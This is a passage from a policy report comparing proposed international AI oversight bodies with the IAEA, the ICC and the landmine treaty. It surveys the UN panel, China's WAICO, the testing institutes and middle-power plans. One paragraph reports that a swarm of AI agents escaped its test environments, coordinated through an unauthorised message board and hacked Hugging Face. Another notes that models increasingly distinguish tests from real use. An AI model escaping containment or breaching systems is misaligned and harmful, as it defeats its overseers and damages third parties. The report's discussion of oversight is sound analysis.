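American military practice changed much less. US forces have not used anti-personnel mines on a large scale since the Gulf War of 1991, and American factories made their last ones in 1997. The United States has also been the largest donor to mine clearance. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Congress stopped exports in 1992 and the army had other weapons. But Obama described his policy as a step towards the treaty, and it matched the treaty's terms everywhere except Korea. The ban therefore seems to have influenced at least some administrations, though none of them had to give up much.

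The mine ban treaty lost members when they felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. They border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia, which never joined, has laid mines across much of eastern Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply. Ukraine tried to suspend its membership, which the treaty does not allow, and it cannot leave until the fighting ends because the treaty bars countries at war from withdrawing. The five that left were at peace, so that rule did not stop them.

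Mines are a minor weapon for most armies, yet five countries decided they could not do without them while a hostile neighbour had them. Members would give up far more under a limit on training AI models if developers outside kept advancing. Countries might accept the limit while the gap between their models and those outside looked small, and leave once the gap began to affect their security. Less demanding rules, such as testing models before release and reporting serious incidents, have a better chance of influencing American companies from outside. But judging by the landmine record, one president could adopt such rules and the next could drop them.

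### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, took effect in 2002 after 60 countries had ratified it. The United States voted against the statute, signed it at the end of 2000 and announced in 2002 that it would not ratify it.

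The Court can prosecute citizens of a non-member state for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States objects mainly to this power, because it could put American soldiers on trial for their conduct in Afghanistan, a member. In 2020 the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor and a senior colleague over an investigation into that conduct. President Biden lifted the sanctions in 2021.

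The second round of US sanctions against the Court has gone much further. In November 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel is not a member, but the Court treats Palestine as one. Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025. By the end of the year, they covered eight judges and three prosecutors, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

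The sanctions freeze a person's property in the United States and forbid Americans to provide that person with funds, goods or services. They also affect judges in The Hague, because many European banks, card companies and websites depend on American firms or the dollar. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, lost his accounts with several American companies, and a travel site cancelled his hotel booking in France. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had cut off the Court as a whole. The order also put American employees and outside experts at risk of prosecution for helping Khan, and some left or stopped working with his office.

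The Court paid staff salaries in advance in case banks stopped its payments, and it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. It has kept the Israeli warrants in place. It also took custody of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, in March 2025 and convicted a Sudanese militia leader that October. The sanctions made work slower and more expensive and damaged officials' private lives, but they did not close the Court. Sanctions on the whole institution, which American officials have considered, could do much more harm.

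European support for the Court also had limits. An EU law can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but in 2025 the EU did not extend it to the sanctions on the Court, despite repeated calls to do so. Hungary let Netanyahu visit without arresting him and gave notice that it would leave the Court.

The United States has imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, probably because the Court claims authority over citizens of countries that never accepted it. It has not sanctioned officials of the CTBTO, which collects data that Washington uses and has no power over Americans. An AI agency that published risk assessments and shared warnings would be closer to the CTBTO. If it inspected an American company's data centre in France or South Korea with only the host country's consent, it would be closer to the Court and would probably face a similar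 response.

Such an agency would be wise to choose banks, cloud services and email that Washington cannot cut off, and its members would be wise to agree before it opens how to protect its staff. Both are easier for a new body than for the Court, which had to replace its software while under sanctions. But independent software would not solve the largest problem. If Washington put the agency's inspectors under sanctions like those on Khan, American developers could not lawfully give them models to test, even if the developers wanted to.

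## The UN's AI panel and dialogue, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

None of the international AI bodies employs inspectors, which is probably one reason the US government has voted against them or ignored them but has not imposed sanctions on their staff. The United Nations has a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting of governments. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. A group of mostly rich democracies, including the United States, runs a network of institutes that test models, and a series of summits has produced declarations and a scientific report.

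The IAEA promotes nuclear technology, writes safety standards, verifies that states keep their promises, and refers violations to the UN Security Council. An AI agency would need to do all four in some form.

### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created both UN bodies in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from the same country. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They review existing research on AI's abilities, risks and effects and summarise it for governments once a year, without prescribing policy. The panel does not cover military uses.

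The United States let the resolution pass but opposed the appointments. On 13 February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 appointees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. According to UN India, Guterres announced the appointments a few days later at the New Delhi summit and said the panel's purpose was to replace hype and fear with shared evidence.

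The American vote has made little practical difference so far. Two American academics and two Chinese experts sit on the panel. Governments do not approve its reports line by line, as they do the summaries of the UN's climate science panel, so no country can hold up a report by objecting to a sentence. Most leading AI scientists work for universities or companies, so the US government cannot bar them from working with the panel the way it barred its own disease specialists from working with the WHO.

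The panel published its first report in June 2026, about four months after the vote. It warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, whether or not people misused it, and that the technology was outpacing science and governments, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The panel also publishes short briefs between reports. One, released as the General Assembly opened in September, described how a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

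This is the kind of event an AI agency would want to investigate, but the panel could only describe it. The panel has no right to read a company's logs or question its engineers, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers publish or choose to tell it. The IAEA, by contrast, could send its own staff to collect samples in Iran.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. At its launch in September 2025, Guterres described a system with three pillars: policy, science and capacity. The Dialogue is the policy pillar. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027.

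Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by saying that whole societies were being experimented on "without a plan and without consent". But the organisers never intended to negotiate a treaty there, according to GDN Online. The resolution provides for a non-binding summary by the meeting's two chairs. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

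The Geneva meeting did attract wide attendance. Guterres said later that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI before. Only 28 countries had attended the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. Most of the newcomers have no frontier AI developer. Most IAEA members have no reactors either, yet their membership gives the agency's findings weight that a club of nuclear suppliers would lack. But the IAEA also offers its poorer members practical help, which the Dialogue, after two days of talks, does not yet do.

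### Guterres's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres went further. At the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which the UN organised with Barbados, he called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The UN's own report of the speech, which allAfrica (2026) carried, lists what he wants in it:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing;
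- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice.

Guterres asked for the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted developers to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other's accidents.

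"Independent oversight" could mean an inspectorate or something much weaker, and UN officials have encouraged both readings. Three days before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the world needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In all three industries, inspectors have legal powers. The kind of framework Gill described would leave those powers with national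 governments, which for most of the leading laboratories means the US government.

A year is also very little time for the UN. On 22 September 2024, governments agreed in principle to create the panel and the dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact. They took another 11 months to settle the terms and almost six more to appoint the panel's 40 scientists. The whole process took nearly 17 months, even though the panel has no power over anyone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

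### How governments and companies responded

Global Issues reported that the United States planned to send a senior diplomat to the Bridgetown summit and that Chinese experts were due to attend. Their attendance would be weak evidence of either government's view of the framework, because the summit had no negotiated outcome and no government had to accept or reject it there.

Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, went further than the UN. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, she said that it should be a condition of the sale. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of a recent French appeal on AI security before entering a market. Both leaders proposed using access to customers as leverage, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade in CFCs.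 Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and could not by itself make OpenAI do anything. A larger group of buyers might be able to, and several groups of middle powers have begun to organise.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also addressed the meeting by video. He said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Many governments there would agree. Participants asked for shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' AI capacity.

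Gill gave a reason to treat this as a security matter as well as a development one. Citing the World Bank, he said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has broken into its hospitals' computers, let alone report it to an international body.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered at the Security Council on 24 November. He called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology worldwide, according to *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. He opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and building technological barriers, an obvious reference to American controls on chips. Xinhua's account includes no offer to open Chinese laboratories to anyone.

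### The Security Council

On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, spoke of a danger that no country could contain alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also spoke, and all four said that the speed of AI's development was creating risks.

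The five countries that hold vetoes did not agree on what should follow. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting summarises their positions:

| Country | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | Countries should write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that companies are transparent and prepare better for accidents |
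| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to press pause |
| Russia | Humans must stay in control, but each state should decide how |

If an AI agency referred violations to the Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and Russia, which both reject international control of AI, could each veto a response. France argued that the Council should deal with AI because models give more people access to expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. That argument might help with a report about a terrorist group, but it would not help with one about an American laboratory.

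### What the WAICO agreement provides

In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that establishes WAICO, with Guterres present. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Serbia. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. China is the only one of them with leading frontier developers.

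Most of these countries have signed but not ratified. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

Magliveras has analysed the text article by article. Beside the IAEA's Statute it looks like this:

| | WAICO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
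| Ratifications needed to start | 3 | 18, including at least 3 of 5 named states |
| Governing bodies | A council of all members and a secretariat | General Conference, 35-member board and secretariat |
| Voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members present and voting | Simple majority on most matters |
| Money | Dues, gifts and income from projects | Dues and gifts |
| Notice needed to leave | At least one year | None |
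| Power to inspect | None | Under agreements with each state |

The low number of ratifications required should let WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras points out that if only three countries had ratified, two would make a quorum and the organisation would in effect be bilateral. With all 38 founders as members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted. China has one vote, like every other member, and no veto.

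The agreement sets no figure for the budget. The council will set members' dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into contribution classes, and may consider what each country can afford. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, but the council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

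The World AI Cooperation Organization's work is limited to civilian AI. Its listed functions are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, build members' skills, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. Its stated purposes include addressing AI's risks together, but its listed functions don't include testing models, collecting incident reports or entering data centres. The council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a testing centre without changing the treaty. To send inspectors into a member's laboratories, the organisation would need that member's consent or a new agreement.

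### China's case for WAICO, and the doubts

At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping said China was answering a call from the global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative Xi announced in 2023, and said every nation needed a seat at the table. China's foreign ministry has since said the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries.

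For many of those countries this is a reasonable offer. Washington has shown that it can withdraw a model overnight, and Pax Silica was built around states with chips, minerals or money. Any state can join WAICO, regardless of its form of government or its AI industry. China also presents the organisation as an addition to the UN. The agreement commits WAICO to bringing its work closer to the UN process, and China was among the countries that let the panel and the dialogue go ahead.

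Sceptics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence. Magliveras calls it a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and cites an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, who expects China to use WAICO's work to shape discussions at the UN. If a bloc of 38 countries had already agreed on technical standards in Shanghai, it would arrive at the next Global Dialogue with a draft. Supplying AI could also give China influence. A government that builds its tax office or schools around Chinese models, with Chinese training and perhaps Chinese money, will find it expensive to change suppliers later and may hesitate to criticise its current one.

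These worries are plausible, but so far they are about what WAICO might do, because it had no staff or programmes to judge when China ratified. The same worries apply to the IAEA's early years, but the agency became more than an American project because the Soviet Union joined and wanted inspections to work. No comparable rival of China has joined WAICO, and Magliveras doubts that its promoters care much about attracting Western states.

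For AI security, the more serious weakness is that China has not used the organisation to accept any duty of its own. If Beijing let a WAICO team test Chinese models before release, other countries would learn something that neither the UN panel nor any Western institute can now find out. The agreement doesn't forbid such testing, but none of its provisions would lead to it.

### The network of testing institutes

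National bodies have the most practical experience of examining models. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2024 ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The American institute chaired the network and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

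The institutes have run joint tests to see whether they would reach the same conclusions about the same model. They first tested Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. In a later exercise, they tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards worked slightly less well outside English. The UN panel later recommended, in a brief published the day before the Bridgetown summit, that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find where the systems fail or are unsafe.

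Getting consistent results from AI tests is slow, technical work, but the IAEA depends on similar work for nuclear inspections. Laboratories in Austria and Japan have to get the same result from the same dust sample, or the accused state will dispute it. AI testers are much further from that consistency. They can change a model's score by wording the questions differently or giving the model more time to answer.

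American participation has changed in tone more than in form. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and Britain replaced the word with "security" in the name of its own. That December the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the United States still a member. The United States appears willing to cooperate internationally on measuring models as long as no one else decides how to act on the results. The CTBTO has kept American funding and attention for 30 years on much the same terms.

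If the United States left the network, the other nine members would keep their methods and staff. Britain's agreements to test American developers' models do not depend on US membership, but the companies must be willing, and since June 2026 they have also had to consider whether the Commerce Department might object.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summit process has its own scientific assessment, which is older than the UN's. After the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned a report on the state of knowledge about advanced AI, which Bengio has chaired since. About 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD have nominated people to advise them. Like the UN panel, the experts make no policy recommendations.

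The United States supported the first full edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, in February 2026. The report came out anyway and drew heavily on research by American universities and companies. It found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which is a problem for any agency that plans to rely on testing alone.

Bengio leads both the Safety Report and the UN panel, but the two have different strengths. The smaller group of countries behind the Safety Report can publish quickly on dangers at the frontier, while the UN panel has a mandate from nearly every government and covers a wider subject, including development. A government that voted for the panel cannot dismiss it as a British project, as it might the Safety Report. The United States can dismiss both, because it voted against the panel and withdrew its support from the report.

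### What the summits agreed

Four summits have met since 2023, and their declarations have attracted more signatures as they have asked for less about safety:

| Summit | Main declaration | Signatories | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders supported safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 10 countries and the EU | Signed |
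| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be inclusive, sustainable, open and trustworthy | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI's benefits should reach everyone | Almost 90 countries and organisations | Endorsed |

Seoul is the partial exception, because only a small group of leaders joined its main declaration. China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts. None of the four texts is binding, and none created a body to check whether anyone acted on it.

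At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and the United States did not sign the joint statement. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the text dealt too little with national security and gave too little practical clarity on global governance. The others signed without them. Twelve months later, in New Delhi, the United States and Britain both endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation.

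Barrett's model of climate treaties similarly predicts that agreements nearly everyone joins tend to require little. But the Trump administration rejected the Paris text, which also required little. A weak text is therefore not always enough to bring in the United States, because its wording and politics matter too. An agency's founders would be unwise to strip their treaty of content in the hope of an American signature.

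### Which of the IAEA's functions exist for AI

| Body | Promotion | Standards | Verification | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | None | Supplies evidence for them | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion | Discussion | None | None |
| WAICO | Main purpose, but no programmes by November 2026 | May coordinate members' standards | None | None |
| Testing institutes' network | Little | Develops shared test methods | Members test models, mostly with developers' consent | None |
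| International AI Safety Report | None | Supplies evidence for them | None | None |
| Summits | Voluntary pledges | Voluntary principles | None | None |

Promotion is the best provided for of the four functions, or soon will be, because countries want it and it threatens nobody. WAICO, the summits and Guterres's proposed fund for AI skills could all provide some. The IAEA attached inspections to the material it helped to supply, but WAICO's functions include no such condition, so a country can take the training and models without accepting any check on how it uses them.

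There are many principles for AI, such as that it should be "trustworthy", but hardly any standards that an inspector could measure a system against. The testing institutes are closest to having usable standards, and Guterres's framework could give their methods wider authority if governments adopted them through the UN. That would not need American consent, since the General Assembly can approve a text by majority vote, as it did with the panel.

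Verification hardly exists at the international level. Developers normally decide whether institutes can test their models, and each institute answers to its own government. No international body can require an unwilling state to provide a model, an incident log or a list of chips. The network of institutes has trained testers, but it lacks WAICO's treaty and Chinese membership, and WAICO has no testers. Neither could inspect a site in the United States without American permission. Between them, they include every other country with a leading AI developer, but they have no arrangement for working together.

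Referral to the Security Council would be meaningless, because a referral is a finding that someone has broken a rule, and there is not yet an international rule on AI for a state or company to break. The Council is willing to hear warnings about AI, and did so twice in the autumn of 2026.

The UN panel and the Safety Report help governments agree on how large the danger from AI is. The IAEA's founders, working after Hiroshima, did not need to assign that job to anyone. Until governments agree, few will let a foreign inspector into a laboratory.

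## Middle-power plans for acting together on AI

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that the old international order was not coming back. He was speaking mainly to middle powers, states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight. He argued that a middle power negotiates from weakness when it deals with a great power alone, so these countries should form a different coalition for each issue, an approach he called "variable geometry". The transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026) includes one line on AI cooperation, in which Carney said Canada was working with other democracies so that "we won't ultimately be forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are the mostly American companies that run the largest data centres.

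Carney proposed no AI agency and did not mention dangerous models. He was worried about dependence, and a government with that worry may want more data centres of its own but not inspectors in them. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that building a new coalition for every issue takes time and stretches scarce resources. This approach also leaves regular partners fewer chances to trade a concession on one subject for one on another.

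### What governments have agreed since Davos

The agreement closest to AI security is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut their systems down when something goes badly wrong. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

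It is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Still, two leading American developers made commitments to foreign governments in a text their own government had not joined. That is some evidence that an agency could get voluntary cooperation from American companies, at least until Washington objected.

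Canada and the European Union launched an "Alliance for the Future" at a summit in Montreal on 30 October and promised to work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments. But *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) found that only three of the summit's many technology announcements had got past the proposal stage: a digital trade agreement (not yet in force), a pact between competition authorities, and Canada's entry into Europe's supercomputing programme. Canada can now use the programme's AI computers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026).

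Governments have put more money into national projects than into joint ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* notes that Canada has committed C$2 billion to computing, while Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on a single data centre in Alberta. Canada has no general AI law, because its bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. South Korea pays rival groups of companies to build national models. The European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for up to seven very large data centres, called gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors.

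### Pooling computing power to build a frontier model

The most ambitious plan for independence is a joint frontier developer. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that no middle power can afford one alone but a group could. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and several researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

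The plan relies on the fact that a model has to be trained only once, while the cost of using it rises with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Ten countries could therefore share the cost of training one model and then each run it on their own computers.

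The blueprint projects the cost of the largest projects by extending past trends:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

If ten countries split the 2028 cluster equally, each would pay about $2 billion, more than Canada has committed to computing in total. The training figures leave out salaries, and leading developers may carry out several such runs a year. The figures may also be too low. According to the blueprint, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the blueprint's estimate.

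Existing computing capacity is small. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The dataset covers only known clusters, so the true numbers are much higher, but the proportions are still informative. A training run of 5×10^26 operations would occupy all 79,000 chips for about six months.

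The plan therefore depends on new construction. The blueprint projected that Europe would have five gigafactories by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips. Together they could finish the same run in about a month. The 2027 date now looks optimistic, because the Commission opened its tender only in July 2026. Most of the chips would also come from American companies, according to the blueprint's notes.

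Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries, large computers and a more responsible project could bring back many leading machine-learning researchers who have moved abroad. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes anyone born elsewhere who has since moved to California, so it measures how many researchers have some tie to another country, not how many would leave their jobs.

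Under the blueprint, most of the work would take place at a few central sites. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, perhaps in proportion to their means as at CERN, and receive rights to use the models. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers, to avoid the slow consensus-building that has held back other international ventures.

An AI agency might gain access to a frontier laboratory whose owners would admit inspectors. Inspectors could learn how to check a training run there, and members could show that inspection need not leak secrets. This would not give inspectors access to laboratories in the United States. The blueprint predicts indirect influence: governments with a strong model of their own would have more weight in negotiations, and a responsible project would compete with less careful ones for staff.

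Forethought, a research organisation that wants middle powers to take advanced AI seriously, advises them to secure access to American models and build the factories, robots and semiconductors that powerful AI will need, rather than try to build frontier models themselves. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted 21 national projects training models below the frontier from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Pooling these efforts would reduce duplication even if the resulting model did not reach the frontier.

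### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A second group wants middle powers to stop the most dangerous AI development instead of joining it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* outlines a binding agreement that could start without either superpower. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht attributes this approach to Conjecture and ControlAI, which both campaign on AI safety.

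They start from the view that a middle power cannot win a race to superintelligence or make the superpowers stop. It might ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". Even a loyal ally would gain nothing if the technology escaped human control, so they think most middle powers would do better to oppose the race together.

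The draft has four main parts:

- **Trade limits.** Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them.
- **Rising penalties.** As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Joint action.** The treaty would fix in advance which act triggers which penalty, and all members would respond together, so that retaliation would not fall on one of them alone.
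- **Self-defence.** In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

The treaty would borrow its inspections from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) plan for a ban, led by the US and China, on training runs above 10^24 operations. Under MIRI's plan, members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so (*Summary*, 2026). The middle-power draft would require members to put pressure on outsiders, which MIRI's plan leaves optional.

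The treaty would take effect when its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce well over a quarter of the world's GDP but have only about 9 per cent of its people. India alone has almost 18 per cent. Without India, the coalition would need several populous developing countries, and two obvious candidates, Indonesia and Brazil, have signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The threshold measures how much economic pressure members could apply, not how much computing power they have, so the treaty could start with members that had hardly any computing power to inspect.

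The drafters expect staying out to become more damaging as more countries join, until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first. Economists' models of trade measures allow for such a tipping point, but only if enough countries commit and the measures survive retaliation. The drafters acknowledge that the plan depends on timing. A superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept even complete isolation for a few years in exchange for permanent dominance.

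The self-defence clause is the weakest part. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would agree that training a model is an armed attack. NATO members that signed the clause would also be reserving a right to use force against the United States, which protects them and has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. If nobody believed the threat, it would probably not deter anyone, but signing the clause could still damage the alliance.

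Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, praises the drafters for being honest about what such a plan would require, but thinks those requirements show that it cannot work. Each member could gain a great deal by defecting, for instance by accepting a private American offer of chips. Joint penalties spread the harm from retaliation, but members would still be tempted to take such an offer. They would also have to keep their commitment to act together through elections in a dozen or more countries.

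A version of the treaty without the embargoes and the self-defence clause would be much easier to join. Members could agree to inspect their own data centres, report incidents and refuse to buy models without independent testing. This would be a plausible founding treaty for an AI agency, though it would not achieve the drafters' goal of stopping superintelligence.

### Buying together and setting terms for the market

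Governments spend large sums on software for hospitals, power grids, ports and railways. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others bind themselves to buy from each other's suppliers in fields where security and legal control matter more than price. This would give those suppliers steady income and data from real use. The countries would pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, but keep control over applications.

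The proposal is more modest than a joint frontier laboratory. Members would keep buying American chips and use American or Chinese models wherever they could adapt them safely. Even so, Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds can now provide only tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but every member state must agree to its long-term budget.

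Joint buyers could also set security conditions. A contract for a hospital system might require the developer to let an international body test the model, report accidents to that body and keep logs that the body's staff could read. Public buyers can do this without a new law, but a supplier that refuses loses only the contract. Conditions on market access are stronger because they cover all sales, including those to private companies. The six governments that signed the Paris Call have not adopted President Macron's idea of making its principles a condition of market access.

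Washington may regard even joint purchasing as disloyal. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The draft said membership of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain alliance, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". China's new organisation was the immediate target, but the wording could also cover a body that Japan and the EU might found. Reuters could not establish whether the department had sent the letter.

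### What the supply chain could be worth

Several middle powers control something American AI developers need. The table sets out how they might use it.

| Source of leverage | Who decides | How soon a restriction would bite | What US export rules already govern | What retaliation could hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports | A year or more for new machines; months if ASML stopped repairs | Machines that use American technology | The light sources ASML makes in California |
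| Japanese materials | Japan's government | Weeks or months, as stocks run down | Little of what Japan sells to allies | Car exports; military protection |
| Korean memory chips | South Korea's government | Weeks or months | Sales of the fastest memory to China | Chip exports; military protection; Korean factories in China |
| Taiwanese manufacturing | Taiwan's government | Almost at once | Advanced chips for China | The weapons Taiwan needs to deter China |
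| European consumers | The EU and its member states | As soon as a product leaves the market | What American firms may supply, not what Europeans may buy | Exports; access to American models and cloud services |

US export rules mostly stop allied companies from selling to China. Under one of them, the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 this rule led TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to stop taking orders from Huawei. But an export rule cannot force a Dutch or Korean company to sell to an American customer, so allied governments could lawfully withhold goods from the United States if they changed their own rules. The last column lists what deters them from doing so.

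Lithography is the most famous of these chokepoints and one of the slowest to take effect. Factories that already have ASML's machines would continue to make chips, so halting sales of new machines would limit growth in output before it reduced output. Refusing to repair existing machines would work faster. The Dutch government could also hurt Nvidia only by cutting off TSMC, so the restriction would directly target Taiwan rather than the United States.

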